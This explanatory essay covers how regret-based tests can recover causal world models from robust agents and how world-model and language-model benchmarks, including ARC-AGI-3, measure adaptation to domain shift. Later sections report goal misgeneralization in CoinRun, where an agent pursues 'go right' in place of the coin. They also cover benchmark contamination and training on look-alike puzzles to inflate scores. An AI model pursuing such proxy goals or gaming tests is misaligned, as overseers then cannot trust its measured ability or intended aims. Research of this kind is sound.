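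One of the assumptions looks too strict. It requires that no decision be best for every setting of the other variables that directly affect the utility. In the workshop paper's own example, an AI system controls a sprinkler and is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for running the sprinkler. Suppose wet grass is worth 10 and the penalty is 2. For any fixed state of the grass, leaving the sprinkler off is better, so the assumption fails. But the best decision still depends on the weather. If either rain or the sprinkler is enough to wet the grass, the system should run the sprinkler whenever the chance of rain is below 80%. Let p be the natural chance of rain, and suppose an observer leaves the weather alone with probability q and forces rain otherwise. The observer would see the decision switch at q = 0.2/(1 − p) and could work out p from that value.

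Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the procedure to agents that act over many steps, by treating two consecutive steps as a single diagram. The procedure can then recover causes that act within a step, such as a pump that wets the floor at once. Success at many different goals is not enough to determine these causes. But the procedure requires the environment's rules to stay the same over time. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, irrigation makes no difference to the soil in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated, so an observer who studied two rainy days would conclude that irrigation never affects soil moisture.

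If several agents share an environment, an observer may be able to recover the whole model from one robust agent and then calculate the best policies for the others. The workshop paper illustrates these results with worked examples instead of simulations and describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

### Good regulators and selection theorems

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, which can be trivial. In town B, for instance, "always carry" is optimal without a forecast, and it is a deterministic function of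 the weather because it gives the same action in every state.

Testing the agent under many shifts removes this weakness. "Always carry" has a regret of 1 in town A without a forecast, so an agent with low regret in every town has to vary its policy. The points at which its policy changes give information about the environment. Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

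Both are what some researchers call selection theorems. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* describes the aim of such theorems as proving that agents selected under some criterion have some property, such as a world model or a modular structure.

Nayebi takes this further by requiring low regret only on average. Besides the result about memory and bets, he proves one for agents that see the whole state and may choose at random between actions. Each test asks the agent to bet on how often an action will lead to a certain state in n attempts. If the average regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is r, an observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities with an average error of at most

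t/√n + r/c,

plus a term of order 1/n. Here c = 4g/(1 + 2g) and t = √((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)), and one can choose any margin g between 0 and 0.5. With g = 0.25, the bound is about 1.73/√n + 1.5r. For 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1%, this is 0.032.

More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, which is always larger than r. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 0.05, so guessing zero for every transition gives an average error of 0.05. The bound is therefore uninformative there unless the average regret is below 5%. It is also of little use for tests with a single attempt, where Nayebi notes that a constant policy can be enough, as it can for the good regulator theorem.

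Nayebi also shows that this method recovers what would happen after an action but not, in general, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the warehouse robot skids 30% of the time when it brakes hard and 10% of the time when it brakes gently. If it has just skidded after braking hard, these percentages aren't enough to determine whether braking gently would have prevented the skid. The chance that it would have skidded anyway could be anything from zero to one third.

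The same paper also has results on how the agent organizes its knowledge. For example, if the tests come from several regimes with different rules, the agent's internal state has to be sensitive to which regime it is in.

### Does the agent have the model, or does the observer?

These extraction procedures use only the agent's choices, not its internal workings. Suppose Dora knows that it rains on 10% of days in town A and works out her policy from that. Eli follows an instruction on a card, "Carry the umbrella if an outside cause forces rain on more than 11.1% of days." They make the same choices in every mixture of usual weather and forced rain, so an observer would recover the same 10% chance of rain from both, even though Eli might not know how often it rains.

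Richens and Everitt claim that the agent's policies are *informationally equivalent* to a causal model, meaning that anyone who could answer a causal question using the model could also answer it using the policies. This holds for Eli's card, since 11.1% implies a 10% chance of rain given the two penalties. But an observer has to know the penalties and do the algebra, so it is a stretch to say that Eli himself has learned the model.

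A new goal can sometimes distinguish the two. If the penalty for getting wet rises from 10 to 15, Dora can work out that she should carry the umbrella once an outside cause forces rain on more than 3.7% of days. Eli's card still gives 11.1%, and he can't correct it unless he works out the chance of rain. A test that changed both the environment and the goal would therefore give better evidence of whether an agent can use its knowledge than one that changed only the environment.

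Researchers can also look for a model inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even when the altered board was unlike any in its training. This is direct evidence, which no list of policies can provide, that the network used the representation.

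The recovered model may describe only what the agent believes, rather than the world. Someone who thought it rained on 5% of days in A would switch at q = 0.842, and the observer would infer a chance of 5%. The person's regret would never exceed 0.42 a day. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, suggests that a suboptimal agent's causal beliefs may be worth extracting for their own sake. They could reveal, for instance, which parts of its environment the agent considers safe to manipulate.

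The recovered model also depends on which variables the tester chose. Suppose the pump and the floor don't affect each other, but storms both switch on the pump and wet the floor. Forcing either one into a given state then has no effect on the other. A tester who left storms off the list would conclude that the two are unrelated and that the pump runs while the floor is dry on 25% of days, when the true figure is 10%. The robot's choices under usual conditions wouldn't expose the mistake, because its costs depend only on how often the floor is wet and how often the pump is on.

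Richens and Everitt avoid this by assuming that the list includes all common causes. They argue, plausibly, that such a list always exists, but the tester still has to find it. They also hope to extract causal models from systems that control things people don't fully understand, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor, but the people who most need such a model may be the least able to list the right variables.

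### What a finite test can support

The theorems assume that the agent succeeds after every mixture of local interventions, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. Even a finite version of this test would be very large, since the number of settings that Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure has to try grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint settings, and thirty have more than a billion. Richens and Everitt accept that their set of shifts is large, but they expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, though less.

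In the umbrella problem without a forecast, a smaller test can still limit how likely rain could be. Suppose an examiner tries eleven mixtures, with q going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The person carries the umbrella up to q = 0.8 and leaves it at home at 0.9 and 1. If all these choices are optimal, the chance of rain under usual conditions is at most 11.1%. If the person's regret could be as high as 0.5 in any mixture, the limit rises to 16.7%. If the examiner knows only that the average regret over the eleven mixtures is at most 0.1, the limit rises to 21.6%, because all the regret might come from the two mixtures where the person leaves the umbrella at home.

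The examiner would normally have to know the chance of rain already to calculate the regret, so the test is useful for learning about the person, and a few well-chosen shifts can reveal quite a lot. Suppose the examiner wants to know whether someone in town A, who now sees the forecast, understands that the weather affects the forecast and not the reverse. If an outside cause forces rain on some share of days, chosen at random, someone who understands this should ignore a forecast of "dry" only once the share passes 44%, while someone who believes that forecasts affect the weather should start ignoring it at 18%.

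Two shifts are enough to tell these people apart. If someone follows the forecast when the share is one third and always carries an umbrella when it is one half, those choices fit the first belief but not the second, and they also rule out a person who never changes policy.

But they don't rule out a person who follows the forecast unless it rains on more than half of days. In town A, this rule gives the best policy for every share of forced rain, and it doesn't require any beliefs about causes. To detect someone using it, the examiner needs a different kind of shift, such as a display that jams on "dry" in a town where it rains on 40% of days. There the rule has a regret of 2 a day, while someone who knows what a jammed display means has none. Passing this test would show that a person isn't using the simple rule, but they could still be using a longer one with an exception for broken displays.

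## How learned systems are tested and what the tests have found

In the jammed-display example, the regret of 2 a day is easy to calculate because we know how often it rains. Engineers who test a robot or a language model seldom know the best possible result in the new domain, so they often report raw performance instead.

Raw performance can exaggerate a failure to adapt, as in the move from town A to town B, where most of the extra loss came from the wetter weather. It can also hide a failure. Someone who carries an umbrella every day has a loss of 2 in B and the same loss after moving to A. But the best policy in A has a loss of 0.72, so their regret has risen from zero to 1.28.

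### Scoring an umbrella app

Suppose an app advises its owner each morning whether to take an umbrella. It records whether each forecast was right. If at least two of the last three forecasts were right, the app follows today's forecast. Otherwise, it advises the opposite. After a month in A, the owner moves to C, and nobody tells the app.

On the first morning in C, the app's record covers three days in A. There is a 90% chance that at least two of those forecasts were right, so the app will probably follow the forecast. Its expected regret is 0.90 × 1.56 = 1.40. The chance that it follows the forecast falls to 70% on the second morning and 30% on the third. From the fourth morning on, the whole record comes from C, and the chance is 10%.

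These figures need to be compared with baselines. A frozen copy of the old policy shows what happens without adaptation. The best fixed policy shows how well an agent can do without finding out where it is. For someone who might be in A or C, that policy is never to carry an umbrella. An agent that knows about the shift shows the best performance possible. The table also includes a second app, which follows every forecast for five days, then reverses every forecast after its developers retrain it.

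| Agent in town C | Regret on day 1 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Total over 10 days | Over 30 days | Over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of A's policy | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 93.6 |
| Best fixed policy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| App with a three-day record | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Retrained app | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Agent told of the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

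Over 30 days, the app with the three-day record avoids 84% of the frozen copy's regret, but never carrying an umbrella avoids 82% with no adaptation. An examiner who compared the app only with the frozen copy would therefore give it far too much credit for adapting.

The two apps have almost the same total regret after 30 days, but they adapt very differently. One infers the change within days but keeps making mistakes because a three-day record is too short. The other does nothing useful for five days, then makes no more mistakes. A plot of regret over time shows this difference. A single total does not, and it also depends on when the test ends. Among the agents not told about the shift, never carrying is best over 10 days, the three-day record is best over 30, and retraining is best over 60.

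To make a copy that doesn't adapt, the examiner also has to decide what to freeze. The app with the three-day record adapts without any change to its code, so the examiner has to stop the record from updating. Similarly, a neural network can adapt through its memory while its weights stay fixed, so it makes sense to freeze the two separately.

Some trials should stay in A, where the app with the three-day record has a regret of 0.16 a day because three-day runs of mostly wrong forecasts sometimes happen by chance. The examiner also needs many trials, because the 30-day cost of never carrying has a standard deviation of about 16 and differs from the app's cost by only 1.

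The choice of baseline affects published results too. Yamin and colleagues report that in ForkWorld, the small maze where the "up" and "down" controls are sometimes swapped, agents with memory closed 70–85% of the gap to an agent that knew the domain. They measured this gap from the memoryless agent's success rate of 0.19. An agent that always chose the same arm of the maze would succeed half the time. If the gap is measured from that rate instead, the agents with memory closed only 50–76% of it.

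An informed agent's score isn't always a reliable estimate of the best possible score. In ForkWorld, the informed recurrent agent did no better than the best uninformed agent, so the uninformed agent would seem to have no regret if the two were compared. When examiners can't calculate the optimum, they can train several informed agents and use the best, but the true regret may still be higher than their estimate.

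### Is the new domain really new?

An agent may do well after a shift because it has seen the new domain before. The umbrella example shows one way to detect this. If A and C are equally likely and nobody names the town, no policy can have an average regret below 0.28 on the first morning, which is the value of knowing the domain. An app that averaged 0.05 on its first mornings over many moves must have had another source of information, such as a pattern in the order of the towns.

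A test can be sound even if its domains appeared in training. ForkWorld's agents practiced with both settings of the controls, so the test measured whether they could recognize which of two familiar domains they were in. Learning how an unfamiliar domain works is a different ability, and testers should state which of the two a score measures.

Outsiders usually can't check a large language model's training data. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case where a model's reasoning showed contamination, meaning that benchmark material had been in its training data. The foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose first two versions consist of puzzles on colored grids. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which color. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches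 the benchmark's color code.

This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles or text about them. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private test puzzles, but the model may not have needed to see them. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. After such training, a private puzzle differs only slightly from the practice puzzles, so the model has little to adapt to.

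### World models under visual and physical changes

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides software for changing one feature of a simulated environment at a time. The researchers used it to test systems that plan with a learned world model. In their main task, Push-T, a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position.

The world model turns each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. A planner tests 300 sequences of actions in the model, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and generates new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, the system carries out the resulting plan for 25 steps, then plans again from a new camera image. An attempt ends after 50 steps, so the system plans only twice.

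The three main models learned from recordings of an expert. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their own image encoders, while DINO-WM uses an existing image network. When the start and target came from expert recordings, LeWorldModel succeeded on 94% of attempts, PLDM on 78% and DINO-WM on 92%. When the start and target came from recordings of a pusher moving at random, the rates fell to 50.8%, 50.8% and 20.0%, although the appearance and physics were the same. The table shows the results when the researchers used these random recordings and also changed one feature.

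| Feature changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background color | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Block color | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Pusher size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Pusher velocity | 16% | 16% | 14% |

If each changed condition had 50 attempts, as in the paper's main comparison, a success rate of 16% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The large drops in success for LeWorldModel and PLDM under a new background are therefore clear, but DINO-WM's drop from 20% to 14% could be due to chance.

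A new background color doesn't affect which pushes move the block to the target, so a system that ignored the background could keep the same policy. This makes it a test of robustness, like the photograph of a cow on a beach. LeWorldModel kept working when the background was close to the usual white or had a tint of green, the target's normal color. It mostly failed with strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on particular color contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

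The change in velocity comes closest to a change in dynamics. The same commands then move the pusher differently, so the best plan probably changes. The system would have to infer the change from the pusher's motion alone. But its world model stays fixed during the test, and it sees the result of only one plan before making its last. Its low score shows that its knowledge of the dynamics was too narrow, but it doesn't show that the system would fail to adapt if it had time to learn.

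The comparison also lacks a planner that knows the changed physics. Without one, we can't tell how much of each drop is regret and how much comes from the task becoming harder. Such a planner would be especially useful for changes in mass, friction and gravity, which the software can also make but this comparison doesn't include.

How well the model predicted what happens next was a poor substitute for measuring whether its plans succeeded. Prediction errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A model can presumably mispredict details that don't matter for the plan, or make a small error exactly where the pusher has to touch the block.

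### When a rule changes partway through

Language models can take in evidence during a test because they receive their earlier observations as text. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect when such evidence contradicts what they have learned. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the game Nim. It follows a general procedure called WorldTest, which separates learning about an environment from being tested on it.

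A model first explores a world for as long as it likes, without any reward, and can reset the world whenever it wants. One of three tests follows:

- In *planning*, the model has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. This is a new goal in an unchanged world.
- In *masked-frame prediction*, it sees a recording with some parts hidden and picks the missing part of the final image from six options.
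- In *change detection*, one of the world's rules changes while the model is acting, and the model has to report when. It gets full marks for the exact step, partial marks for a late answer and none for an answer that comes before the change.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every world and on all three tests. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

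The models sometimes detected that the test input contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered according to those rules. This happened especially in masked-frame prediction.

The models also explored less systematically. People spent about an eighth of their actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what the world did by itself. No model spent more than 7% on the two together, and Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat most of their previous actions, which makes it easier to see the effect of one change. Warrier and colleagues think this helped people learn the rules, but say they haven't tested whether it caused people's better scores.

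Change detection measures whether a model can identify a shift, which is only part of adapting to it. The model is told in advance that some rule will change, but not which rule or when, and must report the change. The umbrella app, by contrast, starts reversing the forecast soon after the move but cannot report when the move happened.

A tester could measure adaptation more directly by changing a rule of the planning test while the model is working toward an arrangement. If left and right were swapped, for example, the best moves toward the same target would change. The tester could then count how many more moves the model needs than a copy that was told about the swap.

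### ARC-AGI-3 and the role of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's latest benchmark, puts the model in a game it has never seen. Each turn, the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of colors and chooses an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. The instructions say that it is playing a game and should win, but they don't explain the rules or what counts as winning. Both the environment and the specific goal are new, so the score doesn't measure only adaptation to a domain shift.

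The later levels of a game come closer to a domain shift. According to *Schema* (2026), they recombine the mechanics of earlier levels into harder puzzles, so a model that has learned how the first levels work already has much of what it needs.

The score follows Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning and counts the moves a model needs. If a fairly typical successful person took h moves on a level and the model took a, the level score is

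S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

Exploratory moves count as much as moves made toward winning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the square in the scoring formula heavily penalizes aimless exploration. This rewards quick inference over trial and error, but the total score doesn't show what the model was slow to work out. A tester could run each game in four versions, with or without an explanation of the rules and with or without a statement of the goal. If stating the goal removed most of the wasted moves, the model's difficulty was in working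 out the goal.

The foundation tested each game on ten people and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person may not solve them all. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score of any model, at 0.50%.

That score is for models of early 2026 and is weak evidence about later ones. It also measures play without a *harness*, software that surrounds a model and helps it play, for example by adding tools or instructions. For its official scores, the foundation gives every model the same short instructions and no tools, because it wants to measure the model's own ability rather than the ingenuity of whoever prepared it.

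A harness can matter a great deal when a model's weights don't change during a game, because everything the model learns about the rules then has to be in its context, the text it can see at each step. In the procedure the foundation described in April, the model's entire reply carries over to the next turn, so its notes serve as its memory. When a game runs for hundreds of moves, the model, the software around it, or both must select which observations and notes to keep. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory applies to whatever combination does this, because evidence that the system has dropped can't guide its next move.

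The foundation's own trials show how much a harness can change a score. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0.0% both with and without one.

The model scored 97.1% with the harness, so it could read the grids and send its moves correctly, and something else had held it back. The harness may have kept evidence the model would otherwise have lost, or it may have contained a strategy its human designers worked out. The foundation favors the second explanation, in which case the score partly measures the designers' ability to adapt. Running the same harness on quite different tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

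Results on public games are weak evidence for any claim about adaptation. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 of them by replaying human moves. The foundation keeps 110 other games private and deliberately makes them different from the public ones. *Schema* evaluates its method on the 25 public games because the private ones aren't available for general academic use. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates results on hidden competition games from the results of companies' models on public games. Systems in the competition run offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours, while the companies' results lack standard verification.

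Keeping the test games private doesn't stop a developer from training a model on large numbers of invented games in the same style, as the foundation warns. A high score would then show how well the model plays this style of game. To find out whether it can adapt more widely, a tester would need a kind of task its developers hadn't prepared it for.

### Moving the coin

A model that fails at ARC-AGI-3 may not have worked out the goal. An agent can also have the wrong goal after thousands of hours of successful training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

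During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skillfully to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin, just as copying the neighbor and following the forecast had worked equally well in town A.

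The reward was the same before and after the change, so this is a domain shift. An agent that had learned to go to the coin would have done well in both sets of levels without changing its policy. Nobody told the agent that the coin had moved, but the coin was visible on the screen, so the agent had the information it needed.

Raw success rates can make this failure look like partial adaptation, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the extra 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often their agent would collect an invisible coin.

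More varied training helped a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese, agents kept heading for the upper right corner until the region around it where the cheese was placed during training was quite large.

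### A wrong goal or a failure to adapt?

The CoinRun agent has high regret when measured by coins collected, but very little when measured by reaching the end of the level. An agent that kept falling into pits after the change would have high regret by either measure. A tester can therefore first check whether the old skills still work, then calculate the agent's regret for several goals that training could have taught it.

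A new domain shows which goal an agent has learned only if the possible goals lead to different behavior there. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. They made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The part of the network that estimates future reward produced its highest estimates near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So this part and the part that chose the agent's actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

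In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to look for the color. This isn't obviously a mistake, since nothing in the training showed whether color or shape mattered. A tester who says the agent learned the wrong goal is relying on an intention that the agent could not have discovered.

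Langosco and colleagues also tried to define the distinction mathematically. They calculated two probabilities for a path τ through a small grid. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over agents with different goals, and the second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over arbitrary rules without a goal. If an agent gets little reward after the shift but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), they call this *goal misgeneralization*. The table shows the resulting probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent.

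| Behavior after the shift | Reaches the intended goal? | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | Yes | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | No | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after starting somewhere new | No | 0.07 |

The calculation distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is not acting competently. But it requires a list of possible goals and their probabilities, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

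A tester can also explain the shift to a system that understands instructions and see whether its behavior changes. Suppose Hugo and Iris both follow the forecast in town C, and each has a regret of 1.56. Hugo wants to stay dry but doesn't know that the forecasts are reversed. Iris has learned to do whatever the forecast recommends. If someone tells them about the reversal, Hugo will start doing the opposite of what the forecast recommends, while Iris will keep following it.

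Iris might also carry on because she didn't understand the explanation. The tester can check by asking both of them to bet on the weather, with a prize of 5 for correctly predicting rain and 1 for a dry day. After a forecast of "dry" in C, the chance of rain is 31%, so someone who understands the reversal should bet on rain. Someone who thinks the forecasts work as they do in A would put the chance below 3% and bet on a dry day. If Iris bets on rain after a "dry" forecast and still leaves her umbrella at home, she knows how the town works and is using that knowledge for something other than staying dry.
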